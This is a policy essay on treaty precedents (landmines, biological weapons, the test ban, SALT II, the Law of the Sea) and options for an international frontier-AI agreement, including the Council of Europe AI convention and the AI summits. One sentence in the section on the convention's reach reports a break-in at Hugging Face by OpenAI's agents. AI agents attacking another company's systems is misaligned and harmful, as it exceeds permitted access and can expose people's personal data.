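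A less obvious drawback is that the text can change while nobody is formally negotiating. The New Indian Express' *UN Plastics treaty talks regain momentum* (2026) says that the plan for 2026 included an informal reference document to record progress "without prejudging unresolved issues or introducing new proposals". Cordano's "aid to negotiations", which delegates were to discuss in the second week of December, has a new article on the treaty's scope. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reports that it includes optional language to exclude plastic production, or only production levels. About 100 countries want the treaty to address production, and the United States and Saudi Arabia oppose any limit on it. Cordano says that he has to include everyone, and the delegates can strike the language out. But its supporters now start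 in Nairobi with their position already in the text, and the majority will have to argue for something that the 2022 mandate seemed to have given them.

### A forum without a veto: landmines

A few governments can start their own negotiation without anyone's permission. They invite others to a conference, state its goal in the invitation, and adopt rules that allow decisions by a two-thirds vote. States that reject the goal can stay away or attend and be outvoted.

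The ban on antipersonnel mines began this way after the CCW's first review conference ended in May 1996 with a stricter protocol on mines but no ban. In October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting every government to come back and sign a ban by the end of 1997. Austria supplied the draft. At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay of several years, but the others refused and adopted the text without the United States. In December, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 states signed the treaty, and it entered into force in March 1999.

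Changing forums preserved the aim of a complete ban, which negotiating by consensus would have removed. It also meant going ahead without the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, none of which has ever joined. Even so, the treaty's parties destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade nearly ended. Russia, however, has laid mines across much of Ukraine, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus. They had accepted having an armed neighbour outside the treaty as long as they thought an attack was unlikely.

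States can also take a finished text from a deadlocked forum to the UN General Assembly. Australia did this with the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, after India blocked it in Geneva.

### Two negotiations that did not recover

Mathews writes in *Reflections of a negotiator on the BTWC Ad Hoc Group* that states regretted the lack of verification in the Biological Weapons Convention as soon as they had finished negotiating it in 1971. After a preliminary study by experts, the parties set up an Ad Hoc Group in 1994 to draft a binding instrument. It worked much as the chemical weapons committee had, with a rolling text from 1997 that contained many disputed passages in brackets. In March 2001 its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, circulated a text of about 200 pages that replaced the bracketed passages with his own compromises.

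Dozens of governments were ready to finish on that basis. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States would not accept the text, even with changes. The US government believed inspections would not catch a secret weapons programme, which can fit into an ordinary laboratory, but would expose American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. The group broke up in August without agreeing on a report. In December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the parties suspended their review conference for a year to avoid a complete breakdown. They later settled for annual expert meetings on other measures. Nobody formally cancelled the mandate, and Tóth's text is still available, but no group has negotiated on it since. In 2022 the parties gave a new working group a broader task that includes verification.

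The case is evidence against relying heavily on procedure. Von Wagner and Tóth each turned a long rolling text, in nearly the same way, into a package that states had to accept or reject as a whole. In 1992 the American negotiator urged the other members to accept von Wagner's package, but in 2001 the American negotiator rejected Tóth's. Mathews advised Australian delegations on both chemical and biological weapons between 1984 and 2017, so the second negotiation included people who had seen the first one succeed.

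Talks on fissile material have an older mandate and much less text. A cut-off treaty would stop the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons. In March 1995 the Conference on Disarmament accepted a mandate worked out by the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon. It got past the main dispute, whether the treaty should cover existing stocks, by letting states raise the question during the negotiations. A committee met for a few weeks in 1998 and lapsed. In May 2009 the conference agreed on a programme of work that included the treaty, but Pakistan then blocked the decisions needed to begin. Expert groups under the General Assembly produced reports in 2015 and 2018, but the conference has still not started drafting.

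Pakistan objects that a ban on new production would make India's lead permanent. It believes that India has more material for weapons and could make more, especially since nuclear suppliers exempted India from their trade rules in 2008. India can now import uranium for its power stations and keep its own for weapons. Pakistan therefore sees each year without a treaty as a chance to narrow the gap.

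### What the successful negotiations had in common

| Negotiation | Interests of the main objectors | Experts at work | Sponsor | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, treaty in 1992 | Moved towards a ban after 1987 | Every year from 1980 | United States, later Australia and Germany | Helped design the inspections |
| Landmines, treaty in 1997 | Unchanged, and the others went ahead | For about a year | Canada, Austria, Norway | Little at stake |
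| Biological weapons protocol, abandoned in 2001 | Moved away from inspection | Until 2001 | The chair, with European support | American drug companies resisted routine visits |
| Fissile material, no draft treaty | Hardened after 2008 | Now and then | Canada and others | Little at stake |

Of the factors in the table, a change in the main objector's security interest best distinguishes the chemical weapons talks from the two failures. The Soviet leadership wanted to end an expensive arms race, and Washington came to worry more about chemical weapons in the hands of states like Iraq than about its own need for them. But the landmine ban was able to go ahead without such a change because a partial ban was still worth having.

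Expert work seems to determine how quickly governments can use an opportunity to conclude a treaty. The chemical weapons committee, which already had draft articles on most subjects, finished about 16 months after Bush's concessions of May 1991. If Pakistan dropped its objection tomorrow, the fissile material negotiators would have two expert reports and a few national drafts but no common text. But after six years of such work on biological weapons, the United States still did not accept the result.

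A sponsor can keep a subject on the agenda but can't make objecting states agree. Canada sponsored both the landmine ban, which became a treaty, and the fissile material mandate, which has not produced one. Industry support mattered where inspectors would enter private plants. Chemical companies took part in trial inspections in the late 1980s and publicly backed a chemical weapons ban at a conference in Canberra in 1989, which left governments with fewer commercial reasons to refuse. The biological weapons negotiators never had comparable support from drug companies.

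Four cases can't prove any of this, and a changed interest is easier to find after a treaty has succeeded than to recognise beforehand. The plastics and pandemic talks may be a better test, since some objectors have a commercial interest that no war or change of leader has yet altered.

### Options for a frontier AI text

Two of the four options, renewing a mandate and suspending a session, are not available for frontier AI because no mandate or session exists yet. Governments would first need something like the 1980 working group on chemical weapons, whose members agreed only to define the issues. A similar group could compare definitions of an AI incident or test methods for counting chips without committing anyone to limits. The United States favours shared best practices, so it might tolerate such a group if the mandate didn't mention a treaty.

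The group would have to keep working for its text to stay useful. Nerve agents changed little between 1984 and 1992, so the draft articles about them remained usable, but a fixed compute threshold would become outdated sooner. The parts worth drafting early are those that change slowly, such as inspectors' rights, the protection of trade secrets, the handling of accusations and the procedure for changing a threshold.

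Numbers that will soon be out of date could go into an annex. Article 28 of the Pandemic Agreement lets the parties decide that a technical annex will bind everyone who doesn't object within six months. An AI treaty with this rule could adjust its threshold without another round of ratifications. The rule is less suitable for deciding who inspects whom. If states left verification to a later annex, those that feared cheating would probably want a provision like Article 31, which would delay the whole treaty until states agreed on verification, the issue on which Washington and Beijing are furthest apart. Without such a provision, states could bring the rest of the treaty into force early, but it might contain little more than statements of intent.

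A freeze on new AI chips would preserve the American lead in computing, so China could object to it for the same reason Pakistan objected in the fissile material talks. A cap on the size of training runs would let Chinese companies catch up to the cap, as Trump fears. A text that can survive a long wait probably has to combine the freeze and the cap, or leave the numbers blank until both governments are ready to bargain.

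A coalition of willing states could go ahead without the United States or China, as Canada's did. Its treaty could set common safety tests for models sold in the members' markets, require companies that operate there to report incidents, and stop developers from moving forbidden training runs to the members' data centres. The members could train inspectors and try out verification on their own sites. If the EU belonged, American and Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to pass the tests, because many want European customers. The United States or China could later judge the operating system by its record and join.

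A treaty without the United States and China couldn't limit training in either country or send inspectors there. It would also influence outsiders less than the landmine ban has. Countries that never joined that ban could give up a cheap weapon of modest value, partly to avoid embarrassment, but frontier models earn their developers large sums and may matter to national power. Members could apply the most pressure through the supply chain, because the Netherlands could withhold ASML's chipmaking machines and South Korea could withhold memory chips. But both countries depend on the United States for their security, so they are unlikely to do this to it. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, normally can't join UN treaties.

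If only one of the United States and China joined, the treaty would be less stable than if neither did. The country that joined would be limiting its own companies while its rival went on training, and its government would come under pressure to leave, much as Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty. A coalition that wants both to join eventually could apply rules on testing and incidents at once and delay limits on training until both countries have ratified.

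## Adopted treaties that wait for ratification

Once states have adopted a treaty, its text no longer depends on anyone renewing a negotiating mandate, but years can pass before it binds any government. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI has been open for signature since 5 September 2024 and is not yet in force. Several arms control and maritime treaties have gone longer without entering into force, and governments found ways to use some of them in the meantime.

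### The Council of Europe convention

In 2019 the Council of Europe set up a committee to study whether an AI treaty was feasible, and a successor committee drafted and negotiated the text from 2022. The organisation lists 11 non-member states that took part: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Neither China nor Russia took part, and the organisation had expelled Russia in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. Of the three powers, the United States was therefore the only one whose objections the drafters had to meet.

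The Council of Europe's final text (2024) consists mostly of general duties. Each party must keep AI activities consistent with human rights, stop AI from undermining its courts and democratic institutions, and make sure someone is accountable for harm. People significantly affected by an AI system must get enough information to challenge its decisions and a way to complain to an authority. Parties must also make sure these people know when they are dealing with a machine. Governments must assess risks repeatedly and may ban particular uses. Each party chooses its own measures and can scale them to the severity and likelihood of harm.

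DailyAI's *First international treaty signed to align AI with human rights* (2024) notes that the convention seems to lack specific sanctions, such as fines. The convention relies on a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, to review how the parties carry out their duties and to make recommendations.

### What the negotiators conceded

One of the main disputes was whether the convention should cover companies. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which brings together members of national parliaments, had asked for a convention "addressed to all stakeholders". The United States and several other non-European participants wanted it to apply only to public authorities unless a state chose otherwise. The EU, whose own AI Act covers companies, wanted them included. In December 2023, with one reading left, every provision was still subject to reservations,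 according to a draft released by the Council of Europe (2023).

The compromise lets each party choose how to apply the convention to private actors. A government has to declare its approach when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time. Norway chose to apply the convention's principles to companies directly, the EU will apply them through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures". A US government could also choose other measures and point to existing laws against fraud and discrimination. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* connects the treatment of public and private actors to the forum where states negotiated the treaty. The Parliamentary Assembly approved the draft unanimously in April 2024 but regretted the imbalance between public and private actors, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of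 Council of Europe votes in favour*.

The exemptions for defence and national security are broader, although activities that protect national security must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The exemptions helped keep the United States in the talks, but European governments wanted them too. When they approved the convention, they told the European Commission not to discuss or take any position on national security activities at the Conference of the Parties.

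These concessions made it easier for the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan to sign, but so far none of the five has ratified. The drafters can't take the concessions back, so the text will stay weaker whether or not those states ever join. The concession on companies does less damage than the one on security, because a party can still choose the stricter version for companies.

### One ratification out of five

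By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the convention's entry in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl.

| Group | Signed | Ratified | Counts towards the three members required |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | 15 May 2026 | No |
| Council of Europe members outside the EU | 15 of 19 | None | Yes |
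| Council of Europe members inside the EU | None of 27 | None | Yes, but the EU has ratified in their place |
| Non-member states that negotiated | 5 of 11 | None | No |

The European Parliament consented to the convention on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The member governments approved the convention on 21 April, and the EU deposited its ratification at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău in May. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), only the Union should become a party, because the convention overlaps so much with EU law that the Union alone has the power to conclude it. CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* mistakenly describes the individual member states as parties too.

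The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, and three must come from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Its 27 member states have decided not to ratify separately, which makes the rule harder to satisfy because only 19 other countries could supply the three. Fifteen of them have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, while Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not.

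The convention cannot be in force in early December 2026. It takes effect on the first day of the month that follows a three-month wait after the fifth ratification. Even if the four missing ratifications had all arrived on 24 October, it would have entered into force only on 1 February 2027.

The AI convention's 27-month delay is not unusual. The Council of Europe's data protection convention opened for signature in January 1981 and entered into force in 1985. Its cybercrime convention opened in November 2001, entered into force in July 2004, and now has more than 75 parties, including the United States. Some of the delay is ordinary legal work. North Macedonia, for example, signed the AI convention in May 2026 and planned to analyse it and align national law before ratifying.

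There may also be a political reason to wait. Within 12 months of entry into force, the parties have to adopt rules of procedure by consensus, and the EU will ask for 27 votes, one for each member state. If only four other parties had joined by then, it would hold 27 of 31 votes. A small country might hesitate to join a body that one member dominates, although the consensus requirement would let it block the EU's request if it ratified early enough. Countries that join later have to accept the rules already adopted. If the EU doesn't get its 27 votes, the Commission is supposed to propose that the member states join alongside the Union after all.

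The United States signed in September 2024, and its signature still stands. The database records neither a ratification nor a notice that the United States will not join. Trump's remarks against "globalist regulation" make ratification unlikely during his term, but a later president could still ratify. There is a precedent for such a delay in the cybercrime convention, which the United States ratified in 2006, about five years after signing it.

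### How far the convention reaches frontier AI

Any frontier model fits the convention's definition of an AI system, which covers software that infers from its input how to produce content, predictions or decisions. Once a company has released the model, the main duties apply to a government's use of it, and whichever option the state has chosen applies to a business's use.

The treaty mostly exempts training, because it excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use". The exemption does not extend to testing that could interfere with human rights, so the treaty might cover a case like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, since an attack on another company's systems can expose personal data. It would not cover a training run that stayed inside the data centre, however large. It is unclear whether the exemption applies when a company uses an unreleased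 model for its own work, because the text does not define "available".

The convention does not cap training compute or require a licence. It also adds little for companies that sell in the EU, because the EU will implement it "exclusively" through the AI Act and other existing EU law. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) notes that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI.

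The convention could be more useful as a basis for later agreements. Its preamble allows "further instruments to address specific issues" in the life cycle of AI systems, which would cover a protocol on frontier models. An earlier Council of Europe draft had referred to instruments on the application of AI "in specific sectors", wording that would have fit hospitals or policing better than training runs. But states that did not take part in the negotiations, such as China, can join only after the convention enters into force, and only if all the parties agree to invite them. The convention is therefore poorly suited to an agreement that needs China from the start.

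### The interim duty and SALT II

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention forbids signatories to defeat a treaty's object and purpose before the treaty enters into force. It also covers states that have already ratified, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed". The EU is now in that position with the AI convention. The article does not specify how long a delay would be undue.

A state can end the duty with little formality. In May 2002 the United States did so for the treaty that created the International Criminal Court by sending the UN Secretary-General a short letter stating that it did not intend to become a party. A clear enough speech might also work, but Trump's speech in Shenzhen attacked international regulation in general, so it would be hard to read as notice about one convention.

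Lawyers usually read Article 18 as forbidding acts that would make the treaty pointless or later compliance impossible, which is a narrower obligation than complying with the treaty. If two states sign a treaty to return a painting, for example, the state that holds it may keep it until ratification but may not destroy it.

Political promises protected SALT II, the second US-Soviet agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, for longer than this legal duty did. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. It would have limited each country to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981, with lower ceilings for missiles that carried several warheads. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, and Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate. Ronald Reagan, who had called the treaty "fatally flawed", made clear after taking office in 1981 that he would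 not seek ratification. His administration held that this ended the legal duty, but promised not to undercut the treaty as long as the Soviet Union showed the same restraint.

The United States and the Soviet Union kept to most of SALT II's limits for several years. In 1985, when a new Trident submarine was about to put the United States over one of the limits, Reagan had an older submarine dismantled. In May 1986 he announced that the treaty would no longer guide American decisions, citing Soviet violations. That November, the United States put into service one more bomber with cruise missiles than the treaty allowed. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it.

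The pledge worked because it required little of either side and each could check the other, using satellites to count missile silos and submarines without inspectors. The American military also had reason to want the ceilings, because Soviet factories were turning out missiles quickly and could have built more. But the pledge didn't lead to reductions. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 launchers and bombers when it signed the treaty, and never dismantled the 250 or so it needed to remove to reach the limit of 2,250. The United States also accused the Soviet Union of testing a forbidden new type of missile and encrypting the test data.

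A signed limit on training runs could survive as SALT II did, at least for runs that need a site large enough to see from orbit. But SALT II was easier to keep because missile programmes take years to move from design to deployment. A frontier developer can plan and finish a larger model while a parliament is still holding hearings. A ceiling just above the current models would begin to constrain developers within months, and signatories would be tempted to drop the pledge much sooner than they were in the 1980s.

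Article 18 would also give uncertain guidance. If a treaty were meant to prevent a dangerous capability, one oversized training run might defeat its purpose, since the developer would then have the model. If the treaty were meant only to slow the race, a lawyer could argue that a single run did not defeat its purpose. Governments that signed such a treaty would do better to issue a separate political declaration on the same day, listing what each would refrain from doing until ratification and when that promise would expire.

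### The nuclear test ban and its list of 44

Article 24 of the Vienna Convention lets negotiators choose any condition for entry into force. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has an extremely demanding one. An annex lists 44 states that took part in the Geneva talks and had nuclear power or research reactors, and all of them must ratify the treaty.

Britain, China and Russia in particular did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. India asked the negotiators to leave it off the list, but they refused, and India has never signed. Neither have Pakistan and North Korea. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 to 48 in October 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. The treaty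 cannot take effect for the nearly 180 states that have ratified it because nine of the 44 listed states have not ratified or, in Russia's case, have withdrawn.

The treaty provides no way to bypass the list. States that have ratified can meet to discuss how to speed up ratification, but they can't waive the condition, and the treaty's amendment procedure applies only after entry into force. The negotiating states could agree on a different condition at any time, but the holdouts would have to agree too.

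Even so, in November 1996 the signatories set up a preparatory commission in Vienna through a separate resolution, which needed no ratification. The commission has built most of a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories to detect explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and to sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles. The network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Governments that have not ratified the treaty, including the United States and China, host stations and help pay for the system.

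The commission can't send inspectors to the site of a suspected test until the treaty enters into force. This limit matters most for very small explosions, which a seismometer may not distinguish from an earthquake or a mining blast.

Article 18 is clearer to apply to the test ban than to SALT II, because the test ban forbids a single act. After the Senate's vote, the Clinton administration told other governments that the United States would continue to respect its duties as a signatory. In September 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers jointly declared that a test explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. No signatory announced a nuclear explosion in the treaty's first 29 years, but India, Pakistan and North Korea, which had not signed, all conducted tests in that period.

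It is hard to know how much of this restraint the treaty caused. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before the treaty was drafted, and the United States could maintain its warheads with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. In October 2025 Trump ordered a return to nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. This suggests that the American moratorium depends more on the president's policy than on the country's signing of the treaty in 1996.

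An AI treaty could copy the preparatory commission even if its own limits never took effect. The signatories could set one up to train inspectors, agree on how to count chips and exchange reports of incidents, so that these arrangements would already exist if the states holding out changed their minds. Its job would be harder than that of the commission in Vienna, because seismic stations in one country can detect an explosion in another without revealing much else about that country, but no such network can detect a training run. An AI commission would have to begin with satellite images, trade records and data centres whose owners had volunteered for inspection.

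### Provisional application and the Law of the Sea

Provisional application, which Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows, can last for decades. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

Provisional application also creates legal duties, unlike the voluntary observance of SALT II. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally, but never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitral tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion under that treaty to the former majority shareholders of the oil company Yukos. This case may make governments hesitate to accept provisional application of an AI treaty, or insist on limiting it to a few articles.

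The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea shows how provisional application can help repair a treaty that important states have rejected. States adopted it in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with the United States voting against. The United States accepted most of the text, including the rules on navigation, but President Reagan refused to sign because of Part XI, which put deep seabed mining under an international authority. Part XI would have required mining companies to share technology on demand and accept production limits. A later conference could also have changed the system without American consent, and the United States had no guaranteed seat on the authority's council. Britain and West Germany also refused to sign.

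The convention needed 60 ratifications, which could come from any states. Developing countries supplied nearly all of them, and the sixtieth arrived in November 1993, which set entry into force for a year later. Both sides then had a deadline for reaching a compromise. Without one, the developing countries would have a seabed authority but not the rich members who could pay for it, and the industrial countries would have no say in its rules. Low metal prices had made seabed mining a distant prospect, so concessions were easier to make than they would have been in 1982.

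The UN Secretary-General had been holding informal talks on Part XI since 1990. In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement on the "implementation" of Part XI, by 121 votes to none with 7 abstentions. The agreement left the text of Part XI unchanged but overrode it wherever the two conflicted. It removed the production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology, and it reserved a council seat for the state with the largest economy, meaning the United States. Any state that ratified the convention afterwards also accepted the agreement. A formal amendment would have been slower and could have left states under two versions of the treaty.

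The convention entered into force on 16 November 1994, before enough states had ratified the new agreement. States applied the agreement provisionally from that day, so the original mining rules never operated. The United States signed the agreement and was a provisional member of the seabed authority until November 1998, when that status expired.

Germany, Japan, France, China, Russia and Britain all joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea between 1994 and 1997, but the United States still has not. President Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate in October 1994. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it in 2004 and again in 2007, but the full Senate never voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, the minimum needed to block it. In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, without going through the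 International Seabed Authority.

The changes won over governments that objected to the mining rules, but not senators who objected to having any international authority. Trump's objection to global AI rules sounds more like the senators'. The developing countries still gave up technology transfer, and the changes apply to everyone whether or not the United States joins. Negotiators who amend an AI treaty to bring in a reluctant power could avoid this by making the concession lapse if that state has not ratified by a certain date.

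### Whose ratification an AI treaty should require

If an AI treaty could enter into force only after the United States and China ratified it, either country could block it. Without that requirement, the treaty could enter into force even if neither country ratified it, but it wouldn't bind them.

For limits on training, the veto is less of a drawback than it seems, because such limits would achieve little without both countries. The problem with the test ban is its long list of required states. If each state on a list independently had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be 0.95² ≈ 90 percent for two states and 0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 10 percent for 44. Real decisions are not independent, since Pakistan watches India and China watches the United States, but a long list also gives more states the chance to hold up the treaty over an unrelated dispute.

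The Kyoto Protocol on climate change made its entry into force depend on a share of emissions instead of ratification by named countries. It needed 55 ratifications, including industrial countries that together had produced at least 55 percent of all industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which accounted for about 36 percent, rejected the protocol in 2001. Without Russia's 17 percent, the remaining industrial countries had only about 47 percent, so Russia could bargain over its ratification. It ratified in 2004, after the EU had agreed to terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization.

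An AI treaty could enter into force once the states that have ratified it hold a set share of the world's computing power for AI. A threshold of 55 percent would give a veto to any state with more than 45 percent, which would probably include the United States and exclude China, and Beijing would not accept that. A threshold of 90 percent would give China a veto only if it had more than 10 percent, and its share is uncertain because so many chips are unaccounted for. The two governments would also have to settle whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts as American. Naming the states that must ratify is a cruder method, but it doesn't require measuring computing power.

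Latin American governments found another solution in the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from their region. The treaty was to take effect only after every country in the region had joined and outside powers had accepted its protocols, but any state could waive those conditions for itself and accept the obligations at once. Enough states did so for the treaty to begin operating in 1969. Brazil and Chile ratified without the waiver and were not bound by the treaty's obligations until 1994, when both waived the conditions.

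That design suits countries such as Britain or Canada, which could accept rules on testing and incident reports early because they have no lead in AI to give up. The United States and China are unlikely to waive the condition that both ratify, since it protects each from being bound alone. An AI treaty could therefore require only a few ratifications to set up its institutions, let willing states waive the remaining conditions for themselves, and still require both powers to ratify before limits on training take effect. It should also let the states that have ratified vote to change the conditions after a fixed number of years, which the test ban does not allow.

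The requirement would also have to cover withdrawal. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its parties fall below the number needed for entry into force. If either the United States or China withdrew after the limits on training took effect, the other would not automatically be free of them. Neither is likely to ratify without a clause that suspends the limits as soon as the other withdraws.

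## Summit declarations and United Nations forums

Governments that don't want to wait years for ratifications can issue a declaration instead, and on AI they have usually done so. A declaration doesn't require parliamentary approval or inspections, so rivals can sign one without trusting each other. Companies can also make promises alongside it. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI developers, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. A treaty could have bound those companies only through the laws of their home states.

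The drawback of declarations is that they don't bind later governments. The United States endorsed the AI summit texts of 2023 and 2024 under President Joe Biden, then refused to endorse the 2025 text under President Donald Trump, without having to withdraw from anything. Declarations also seldom establish a conference of the parties that could review whether governments kept their promises. Those promises can lapse if the next summit's host prefers another subject.

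### The four AI summits

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 for a small group of guests. In the summit's declaration, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

In Seoul six months later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe risk, such as a model that could help terrorists obtain chemical or biological weapons. They wanted proposals in time for the next summit. China took part in Seoul but didn't sign the ministers' statement.

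The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds. France and India had widened the subject to jobs, energy and access, and the summit's statement mentioned safety mainly in a list of qualities that AI should have. According to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups had met for seven months beforehand to find points of consensus across the whole of AI governance, from technical standards to ethics. This broad scope left less room for the Seoul thresholds.

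In February 2026, New Delhi hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The declaration consists of voluntary principles under seven headings, or "chakras" (CADE, *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*). Diplomats had written at least some of it in advance. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft sent to EU governments, already had the opening lines of the final text, with a blank for the number of countries.

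| Summit | Endorsers | United States | China | Safety content | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Catastrophic harm and loss of control | A recurring scientific report; national safety institutes |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Thresholds for severe risk | Company safety policies; a network of institutes; no shared thresholds |
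| Paris, 2025 | 61 | No | Yes | Safety as one aim among many | Money for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 91 | Yes | Yes | Secure and trusted AI as one heading of seven | Voluntary projects to share tools and research |

Bletchley had the most durable follow-up, a scientific report on general-purpose AI that the attending countries commissioned. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the latest edition, produced with more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated an adviser. The report has continued even though later summit hosts lost interest in its subject, probably because it has its own staff and chair and doesn't depend on the next declaration.

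### Whether weaker wording brought in more states

The number of governments invited to a summit limits how many can sign its declaration, so signatory counts alone don't show whether language about severe risk deters governments. The two texts that cover severe risk in most detail have fewer than 30 signatories each, while the New Delhi declaration has 91. (Counts vary. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* was followed by a higher count in Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026), which also included two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later.) Britain invited only about 30 governments to Bletchley, so its declaration couldn't have had many more signatories whatever the wording. The hosts in Paris and New Delhi invited far more.

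Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris summit statement, apparently for different reasons. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough about the harder questions of national security, so it refused partly because the text was too weak. The United States gave no formal reason, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Cutting more of the safety language might have pleased Vance, but it wouldn't have persuaded Britain to sign.

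A year later both governments endorsed the New Delhi text, according to ThePrint's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* (2026). The American endorsement is fairly good evidence that wording matters, because the same administration had refused to endorse the Paris text. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that his government still totally rejected global governance of AI, but the declaration was loose enough for it to endorse anyway. However, India joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, during the same summit, so Washington also had a reason to please its host.

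The New Delhi declaration is the first summit text that the United States, China and Russia have all supported. But a later negotiator can't learn much from their signatures about what they would accept in a treaty, since they gave up nothing by signing.

The initially vague texts from the summits on military AI became more specific over time. In The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed a short call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a somewhat more concrete blueprint, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, the hosts proposed 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

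All three military texts were non-binding, so fear of legal duties can't explain the fall in signatures. Some governments were probably uncomfortable making promises so specific that others could see when they were broken. The change of government in Washington explains one lost signature and perhaps a few by its allies, but hardly all of them. Two weeks after A Coruña, the United States and China both endorsed the much vaguer text in New Delhi. The comparison is imperfect because defence is a more sensitive subject than economic development, but it suggests that specific wording deters more governments from signing than strong warnings do, since both countries signed the warnings at Bletchley.

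### From General Assembly resolutions to a scientific panel

At the UN, the United States and China each sponsored a resolution on civilian AI in 2024, and each supported the other's. The General Assembly adopted both without a vote. The American resolution, adopted in March, called on states to stop using AI systems that can't operate in line with human rights law. The Chinese resolution, adopted in July, focused on helping developing countries build AI capacity, but also called for a non-discriminatory business environment. Chinese diplomats could cite that phrase against American export controls, although the resolution gives them no legal claim.

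In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding annex to the Pact for the Future. Russia had tried to amend the pact at the last moment, but the Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment. In the compact, governments decided to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue. They took another 11 months to agree on what the two bodies would do. The Assembly set out the terms in a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

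The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality. Each year they must write a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which means they can describe the evidence for a limit on training but can't recommend one. They can also issue shorter briefs on urgent subjects. Neither the panel nor the dialogue may deal with military AI.

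The United States hadn't asked for a vote in August 2025, but it did on 12 February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members. Its delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's account of the meeting. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The Indiana newspaper The Republic reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

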